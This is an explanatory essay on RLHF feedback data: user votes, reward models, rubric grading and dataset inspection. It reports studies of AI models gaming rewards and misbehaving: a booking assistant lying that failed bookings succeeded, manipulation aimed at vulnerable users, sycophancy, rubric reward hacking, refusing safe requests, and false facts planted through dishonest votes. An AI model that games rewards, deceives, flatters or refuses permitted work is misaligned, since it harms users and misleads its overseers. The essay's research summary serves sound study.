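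Comparing answers to the same task is a good test of what the reward favoured. The recycled examples plausibly played a role too, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without them, so how much they contributed is unknown. Finding the cause took about four months from the first count, even though anyone could measure this fault by searching for a word, which isn't possible with flattery.

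### Who votes, and when

Users rarely vote on answers. Meta lets users of its chatbot put a heart on an answer, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in conversations where people are bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing.

This matters if people who like one kind of answer are more likely to vote. Suppose 80% of users prefer the candid answer about the craft-box business and 20% prefer the flattering one. When they see the answer they prefer, 1 in 1,000 of the first group and 1 in 100 of the second leave a heart. If 100,000 people see each answer, the candid one gets 80 hearts and the flattering one gets 200.

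People also vote before they know how things turned out. The craft-box user would probably give the flattering answer a thumbs-up, then lose money on every box for three months and never return to change the vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions drew more thumbs-up than the baseline. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted, and many told Claude they regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them. The researchers could count regret only when users returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so regret is probably more common than their figures suggest.

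After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is hard to measure. The easiest long-term signal to collect is whether users return to the product, and HH did well on that too. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because troubled people use it more, but frequent use is still a poor measure of benefit. Commercial pressure also favors frequent use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

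A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether another answer would have been better, because the user has seen only one. The vote may reflect the user's mood or the topic as much as the answer. Meta found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the farewell itself may not have earned it. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem, and an A/B test avoids it for the model as a whole by assigning users at random. But both still measure what people like at the time.

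### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They counted every answer without a heart as negative, so a satisfied user who left no reaction looked the same as an annoyed one. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. The model was nonetheless poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

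They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All of them had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and for safety, with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
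|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and even that range assumes that prompts from the same person are independent.

The model had learned that saying goodbye earned hearts. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and it responded to one user's repeated gibberish by repeatedly wishing them a fantastic day. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers didn't get longer, because the reward model had little preference for length. The researchers had checked for that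 preference beforehand, but hadn't thought to check whether the reward model favored "bye".

Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one, and the reward model sometimes scored refusals lower. Voters on Arena dislike refusals too. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem. They conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction when combined with other checks. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a small weight on hearts produced a modest gain with a small loss of helpfulness. The headline figure of 28% belongs to the version that lost the most helpfulness.

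### Users who are easier to please

In Meta's experiment, the model behaved worse for everyone, but a model that can tell users apart might treat only some of them badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with users simulated by other language models.

In one of their settings, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs. Some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest when it gave sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them using information about their character and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

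The other 98% don't outvote them, because training optimizes the answer to each prompt separately, and a prompt that reveals what kind of person is asking can get its own answer. Paid raters offer some protection, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. ChatGPT's memory weakens that protection with real users, and OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

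Harm aimed at so few people is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. Two obvious fixes were also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, the harmful behaviour hardly changed, but the models' scores on the standard tests improved. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. After the filtering, it stopped lying but began talking users out of booking at all.

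The study used no real people, and the researchers designed the settings to tempt the models, which were small by today's standards, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show how often this happens in real products. But the argument depends only on a small group of users rewarding harmful answers, which is plausible. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most vulnerable to constant validation are those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population.

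### Votes cast to mislead

Some users may vote dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who could only send prompts and vote on the answers could plant false facts in a model later trained on those votes. The false facts then came up when other people asked about the subject, and a standard test of general knowledge did not detect the change.

A few hundred dishonest votes were enough to change which of two statements the model picked as true. Success depended mainly on the number of dishonest votes and much less on their share of the total, because ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. When the model had to answer in its own words, planted facts rarely appeared unless there were very many dishonest votes, but a bad coding habit was easier to plant.

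Hillel and colleagues worked with small open models and at most about 10,000 honest votes. A large company collects far more votes and can limit how much any one account contributes. No one has tested whether the attack would still work under those conditions, but a company can't assume that enough honest votes will outweigh those of one determined user.

### Why developers still want user feedback

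Users know what they meant by a prompt, while raters often have to guess. Only users find out whether the recipe worked or the code ran, and they bring problems that nobody would think to give raters. Their feedback costs almost nothing, and ChatGPT can gather more comparisons in a day than most preference datasets contain.

Users reported the problem in both of OpenAI's incidents. Their complaints led to the first search for goblins, and two days of public use revealed the flattery that offline tests had missed. This suggests that investigating complaints is safer than turning every vote into a reward, because a developer who reads a complaint can decide whether the user was right.

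Written comments also carry more information than votes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers to 500 hard prompts and had a model plant faults in them. In one faulty answer, a database command that should delete only inactive users is missing that condition, so it deletes every user. They asked models to improve the faulty answers with and without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the faults with comments and 86.3% without, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with comments and 42.7% without.

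Comments from real conversations produced similar gains. Those results are less certain because they rely on an AI judge's ratings of whether each problem had been fixed, which agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults).

AI judges were also bad at recognising the benefit. The researchers took the planted faults that Gemini had fixed only when it had the comment, and asked a stronger model to choose between the revisions made with and without it. The model chose the corrected revision just 54.6% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that users' comments were worthless.

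Many comments still shouldn't go into general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only about half of the comments contain something that applies to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next answer to that user should change, but a model trained on the comment might leave out the cheese for everyone.

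## Inspecting, correcting and replacing human labels

A developer can read a few hundred comparisons but not a few hundred thousand, so a preference for flattery may go unnoticed in a dataset until a model trained on it starts flattering people. Newer tools summarise what a dataset rewards before anyone trains on it. A developer who dislikes what the summary shows can change the labels or have a model score answers against written criteria instead.

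### Describing what a dataset rewards

The earlier findings about sustainability, refusals and bullet points all came from one method, which Movva and colleagues named after their paper. The developer doesn't need to suspect a particular bias beforehand. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's shows how the two differ.
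2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because so few are active at once, each tends to match a recognisable difference, such as one answer using emojis.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate with its actual values.
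4. A regression estimates how well each remaining feature predicts which answer won.

The regression in the last step is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and training fits α, β and γ to the labels. Including ℓ matters because long answers contain more of almost everything. Without it, any feature that usually comes with length would look popular. Only the regression uses the raters' labels.

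To check how much of the raters' behaviour the features explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model fine-tuned on the same labels. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance on average, and 93% for Arena, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 data. A developer who read the summary of HH-RLHF would therefore miss most of what its raters responded to. This may be partly because the method uses the answers without the prompts. Letting the embeddings interact with the prompt improved predictions on HH-RLHF more than on most of the other datasets.

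The method is also unlikely to detect whether an answer is correct, because embeddings capture what a text is about better than whether it is true. The researchers therefore removed questions that have objective answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. For the craft-box plan, the method might detect that one answer discusses costs, but not that its subtraction is wrong.

Its main limit is that it finds correlations, and raters may choose answers with a feature for some other reason. Some evidence suggests that the features are close to raters' real reasons. In a sample of 5,000 pairs for which Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not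 it caused the choice. Developers can therefore use the correlation as a warning of what a reward model may learn, but to rewrite the rater guidelines they need to know the raters' actual reasons.

### Turning labels back into rules

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), describes a dataset as a list of principles. It shows a model pairs of answers that people have already labelled and asks for principles that would explain their choices, such as "select the more polite output". This reverses the usual procedure of giving a model principles and asking it to label answers. The method then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the method keeps those that match the human labels most often, after subtracting mismatches.

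The researchers tested a list of rules by checking whether a model that followed it could reproduce labels the model hadn't seen. This test is not very informative on ordinary human preferences, because GPT-4o agrees with most of them without any rules. The researchers therefore reversed every label in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without rules, and with 66% of a separate set when given rules derived from only 65 reversed pairs.

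In the original labels, the method found some preferences that few developers would have asked for. When a model judged one answer "overly lengthy", people on Arena and in PRISM chose that answer about 57% of the time. When only one answer used a numbered list, it won 73% of the time in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from inverse constitutional AI, which also missed Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. However, Movva's team was testing its own method, and the count favours a method that finds many specific features. Inverse constitutional AI produces broader rules and needs far less data. Findeis's team used it to derive a list of rules for one Arena user from nine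 labels, but had no labels left to test the list.

Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists can explain the same labels equally well. Two developers could run the method on the same dataset and get different accounts of what its raters wanted.

### Reversing a thousand votes

On Arena, the summary led to a repair. The 31-point penalty for refusing was the largest effect in the dataset. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found answers that rightly refused toxic requests but often lost to answers that complied.

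Researchers trained a small Llama reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its results on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, didn't change significantly. The Arena releases they used held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the reversed labels were a very small part of the data.

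Reversing a label has more effect than deleting it. Suppose 1,000 votes compare an unsafe answer with a refusal on harmful requests, and 800 of them favour the unsafe answer. The best-fitting reward model scores the unsafe answer ln(800/200), or about 1.4 points, higher. If the developer deletes 500 of those 800 votes, the unsafe answer still leads by ln(300/200), or about 0.4 points. If the developer reverses the 500 instead, the refusal leads by ln(700/300), or about 0.8 points.

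The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train a policy. Someone also had to decide that the votes were wrong. The voters had said what they liked, and the changed data recorded preferences they had not expressed. Few people would object to changing a vote on a request for help with a violent crime, but the case is weaker for adult fiction, which some developers allow. Starting with the strongest examples helps because they are the clearest, but further down the list a developer would probably find more needless refusals, which the voters were right to reject. Deleting a doubtful vote is a more modest change, because it doesn't attribute to voters a preference they never expressed.

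The decision also affects how models rank. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A developer can also edit the reward model instead of the labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features that GPT-4o has described in words. Changing the weights on some safety features shifted scores on the targeted data and barely affected other scores. Such an edit is easy to undo, but it depends on GPT-4o having described the feature correctly.

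### Cheap checks while the labels arrive

Arena's voters might give the same answers if asked again, so testing their consistency wouldn't have exposed the problem. Consistency checks find a different fault, labels with no stable preference behind them. Besides repeating some items, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three such checks:

- Reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the judgement changes, the rater may be reacting to the wording.
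- Change the order of the answers, which can catch people who click without reading.
- Compare a rater's choices on several items that involve the same value, such as candour about a craft-box plan and about a plan for a café.

Checking whether the order of the answers affects raters can take almost no extra work. If the software randomly decides which answer appears first, the first answer should win about half the time. With 10,000 labels, a share of 53% would show that position was influencing raters. Randomising also keeps a preference for one position from systematically favouring any feature of the answers.

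Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding raters who consistently misread a criterion by interviewing raters about how they understand it, or by testing statistically whether groups of raters use the same question differently. They don't specify the minimum amount of checking a developer needs to do.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human labels for harmlessness, after its raters' choices had helped make earlier models evasive. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage of training, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

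The second stage is RLHF with a model as the rater. The model sees a conversation, two possible answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic combined these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. The resulting models were less harmful and much less evasive, and tended to explain why they objected to a request. With too much training they became harsh, or added the same reassuring phrases to most replies, presumably because the reward model scored such phrases highly.

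Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that the principles were too general, because an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Anthropic had given its human raters the same freedom, but they at least had different ideas of harm, whereas a single model applies its own to every pair of responses.

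That reading partly comes from earlier human labels. Findeis and colleagues think GPT-4o agreed with AlpacaEval's raters when given no rules because its developers had trained it on very similar preferences. If so, a developer who replaces raters with such a model still depends on earlier raters' judgements but can't inspect them.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues turned to detailed rules after human safety data gave poor results. Their raters had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar prompts, and scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test set.

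The problem came from the mix of examples rather than the scores. Refusals had earned high scores on dangerous requests, as intended, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal with a low score, so the dataset had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. To correct the imbalance, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In another experiment the raters were at fault, because some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere.

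In the new method, researchers write a policy that says which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. They break it down into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" and "is judgemental". A grader model sees the conversation, the answer and one of these statements with an explanation, and estimates the probability that the statement is true. The policy then trains on

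total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the reward model has learned only from helpfulness labels, each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. About 20 of these numbers apply to each kind of request.

To set the weights, a model writes good, flawed and unsafe answers to each prompt, and the researchers minimise

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

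over pairs of them, where R is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

Members of the team then judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Didn't refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
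| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives equal weight to needless refusals and unsafe answers. A developer who cared more about unsafe answers would choose the human labels. The model trained with rules scored only 1.3 points higher than the one without safety training, which could be chance. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users gives clearer evidence that the rules work. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified as safe 86% of the answers from the model without safety training, 95% from the model trained with rules and 99% from the one trained on human safety labels.

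The grader can fail too. Its average accuracy on the statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest. With smaller graders, the policy learned to refuse more safe requests, apparently because a weak grader rewards refusing too readily.

Mu and colleagues make a good case that such faults are easier to repair than bad labels. If the grader classifies firm answers as judgemental, a researcher can rewrite its instructions, and the correction applies to every later answer. With human data, the developer has to explain the change to the raters and may have to discard their old work. The researchers accept that the method suits behaviour that is easy to spell out, and that rules for a good essay would be harder to write.

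### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can go further by setting different criteria for every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually from a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. A grader sees the question, the answer and the criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets divided by the total weight.

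A rubric for the craft-box plan might give 5 points for saying that each box loses $6, 3 for suggesting a price that covers the costs, 1 for mentioning a real strength and 1 for not insulting the user. The flattering answer would score 2 out of 10 and the candid one 10. Anyone can see from the weights how the rubric handles the conflict between warmth and accuracy.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. They tested medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Training with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the same grader's unaided scores. A smaller experiment helps to separate the causes:

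| What the grader used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric based on the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a good answer was enough to produce most of the gain. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. GPT-4o mini was the grader in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored better on the test.

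In one of the published examples, a question about the solubility of boric acid asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence long and doesn't mention them, but the rubric gives 4 points for explaining what they do and 5 for correctly saying which solvent dissolves more of the acid. An answer that questioned the word could therefore score lower than one that treated it as a real term.

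Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use them to penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, where checking only the final answer would reward a solution that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

### How models game a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from Scale AI, examined the grader's mistakes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o mini as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the grader's decisions. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the grader had newly started to credit were rejected by all three checkers.

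The rejected share rose from 39% early in training to 65% on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing while the checkers' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, a much better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

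Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The most common mistake was to give full marks on a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. If the craft-box rubric asked an answer to give the $6 loss and explain that more subscribers would make it worse, a lax grader would give full marks for the loss alone. The graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic.

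A second problem was in the rubrics, and a stronger grader didn't solve it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises results in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. The judges without the rubric rated these answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant than the original model's. The survey also notes that a model can satisfy a criterion about seeing a doctor with a stock disclaimer.

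The same thing could happen with the craft-box rubric. An answer could meet every criterion, invent a survey in which most subscribers said they would pay $60, and still score 10 out of 10, because no criterion covers made-up surveys. Adding criteria against particular faults might not help. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing theirs made no difference to the score. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

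The judges without a rubric were also AI models and could be wrong. AI judges are known to favour long answers, but these judges preferred the original model's shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. The evidence that rewarding inclusion caused the decline is only correlational.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in a grader to study how a model discovers it. They added 0.5 to an answer's score whenever the answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. Any score above 0.5 counted as success. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

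The model began exploiting some biases after about 70 training steps and others only after more than 450. It found a bias sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers, because training was already encouraging those answers. In the two settings where it never learned to exploit the bias, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to produce by chance. The planted bonus was large, so real biases may spread more slowly, and a developer who sees nothing wrong after 300 steps can't assume that nothing will appear later.

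*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies them all. This may well discourage tricks that exploit one or two criteria. It can't help with the invented survey, because the rubric has no criterion that would catch it.

### Whether the data problem is solved or moved

Supporters can fairly say that these methods solve a practical problem. Most of the criteria are readable, so developers can debate them and change them in an afternoon. OpenAI's rules needed 518 human labels and gave a better balance than a larger human dataset that had already needed correcting once. A grader also doesn't get tired or bored, and it can score every new answer during training, so its feedback is always on-policy.

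But graders that replace human raters have similar versions of most of the faults in human labels. A developer who didn't think to tell raters about copying probably won't put it in a rubric either. The graders that credited half-met criteria resemble raters who don't check. A single grader is worse than a group of raters in one respect, because its mistakes don't cancel out and reinforcement learning keeps searching until it finds them.

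The evidence mostly suggests that the problem has moved from the labels to the written rules. Written rules are still worthwhile where people can state what they want, as with refusals, because a bad rule is much easier to find than a bad pattern in 100,000 clicks. They help less where quality depends on things nobody has listed, because a missing criterion is as hard to notice as a missing preference pair. Scale AI's researchers only saw the effect because they also asked judges to compare whole answers without the rubric.

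A developer who trains with rubrics therefore still needs some overall comparisons, preferably by people, to check whether answers improve as the score rises. A small number is enough, because the comparisons only have to reveal a decline, not train a model. If people preferred the original model's answers as often as the judges without a rubric did, 100 comparisons would be enough to show the decline.

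## Is the data harder than the rest of RLHF?

A hundred human comparisons can be enough to show that rubric training has gone wrong, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards needed only 518 human labels. If developers can manage with so few, it is fair to ask whether feedback data is still the hardest part of RLHF. The answer depends on what "hardest" means, and there are at least four possibilities:

- Most costly, compared with computing and engineering.
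- Most decisive for quality, so that changing the data changes the finished model more than changing anything else.
- Hardest to detect when wrong.
- Least fixable with more computing power, so that a larger model or a longer training run wouldn't help.

### What human data costs

Buyers face other difficulties besides the half a million dollars that a small contract costs. Data vendors can't meet demand, according to Lambert, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may help explain why outsiders have so little of it to study.

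By comparison, having GPT-4o score the answers in Tülu 3's preference data cost about $10,000. But Lambert gives no figures for computing or engineers' time, so his account shows that human data is slow and expensive, but not that it costs more than everything else. The engineering is difficult too. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that some prominent people in the field consider the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. A team that downloads a public dataset pays nothing for labels and may spend most of its effort on the software.

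### How much the data changes the model

The best-known evidence that data matters most comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from a fine-tuned model that averaged 56.8 on a set of benchmarks, and varied four parts of the process separately:

| What they changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data (14 datasets, all with DPO) | 51.5 with the worst, 61.0 with the best |
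| Algorithm (PPO instead of DPO) | 0.7 points higher on average |
| Reward model (70 billion parameters instead of a smaller one) | 62.8 instead of 62.2 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning (a broader mixture) | No overall gain |

Depending on the dataset, training made the model 4.2 points better or 5.3 points worse. Prompts mattered when the researchers aimed them at one skill. Mathematics prompts raised the score on a test of school word problems from 46 to 62. Prompts are data too, so this result also supports the claim.

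The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding that data matters more than the algorithm, because the researchers tried fourteen datasets of very uneven quality but only two algorithms, both of which work well. A badly tuned algorithm could have done as much damage as a bad dataset. They also compared the datasets using DPO, and Pan and colleagues cite this study among others as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO.

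The best dataset was synthetic, which is a bigger problem for the claim about human feedback. The study shows that preference data matters a great deal, but not that it has to come from people. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers often use synthetic feedback because studies with people are expensive. Synthetic raters don't get tired or misunderstand the task, so experiments that use them leave out much of what makes human data hard to collect.

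*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of human judgement by training the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on data from three websites. Each dataset had 800,000 preference pairs, based on readers' votes on answers to the same post. The model trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites for specialists, scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora, so the choice of whose votes to use made a difference of up to 15 points. StackExchange also came first on the other four benchmarks. Training on votes from its mathematics board alone produced a score of 83.3, so a broad range of topics doesn't explain its lead.

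Newer comparisons mostly agree that data matters, though some find smaller effects. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models on five public datasets with identical settings. A Llama model that started at 50.1 across 14 benchmarks finished between 50.2 and 54.0, a much narrower range than Ivison's. A separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets. The reward model also makes mistakes, so some of the disagreements may not be labeling errors.

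Djuhera and colleagues built a better dataset from the five. Their first attempt kept only pairs with well-written prompts and labels that the reward model agreed with. On Llama it beat the best original dataset by 0.2 points overall but did worse at coding and following instructions, apparently because the filter had removed too many examples of those tasks. They added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information, accepting slightly worse prompts for the 3,000. The final mixture beat the best original dataset by 2.1 points with 30% fewer pairs, and it came first on all eight models they tested. Models supplied the ratings used to select the pairs, so the improvement needed no new human labels.

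*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) qualifies the case for data's importance. Across about 240 training runs, variants of the DPO loss changed results by about 1 point, which fits Ivison's finding that such details matter little. But the broader choice of training method changed results by about 10 points, as much as the gap between Ivison's best and worst datasets, and model size changed them by about 50. The two studies used different tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The newer study also left out instruction following, where preference data might matter more.

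### Faults that the scores hide

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to a set of 1 million and got no improvement. To find out why, they examined their reward model's scores for answers to the new prompts. The model compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier attempts for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good.

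About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that the model's answers were better than the reference on almost all of them. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Asking people to judge the finished model doesn't always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers usually assess a reward model by training a policy on it and having people evaluate the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can affect both. If raters don't do the craft-box subtraction when they label the data, similar raters probably won't do it when they test the model.

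Developers also measure how often a reward model predicts choices it hasn't seen. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum at 60–75% and say researchers need to work out the true upper limit for each kind of data. Suppose a reward model predicts 72% of choices, and raters agree with each other about as often. If raters pick the better answer 84% of the time, a perfect model would predict 84% of their choices, and the developer should improve the reward model. If they click at random on about half the pairs, a perfect model would do hardly better than 72%, and the developer should work on the data instead.

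Researchers were late to measure the datasets themselves. When Shen and colleagues at Apple proposed their measures of scale, noise and information content, they knew of no existing effort to compare preference datasets, although a few public ones were widely used.

Software faults can also go unnoticed. Other researchers discovered the cut-off passages in the disputed experiment on misleading answers only when they inspected the code. But a cut-off passage is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it, whereas a developer who finds that raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time still has to work out whether that is a fault or what people want. Lambert considers length and formatting habits easier to detect and correct than problems such as sycophancy.

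### What more computing power can repair

Wang and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, and tested them on three kinds of comparison. In the first, one answer contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or an irrelevant reply, and models of every size improved with more data. The second used questions with a right answer, on which the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily and the smallest didn't improve. The third tested subjective preferences. More data didn't help models of any size there, and the largest did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

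Style explains part of this. The larger models had learned to give less weight to length and formatting, while Arena's voters and GPT-4, which supplied some of the test labels, still favored them. When scores were adjusted for style, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but extra data still brought no gain, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. The training votes also came from a different group than the test labels. Training on more votes from one group may therefore not improve predictions of another group's preferences, whatever the size of the model.

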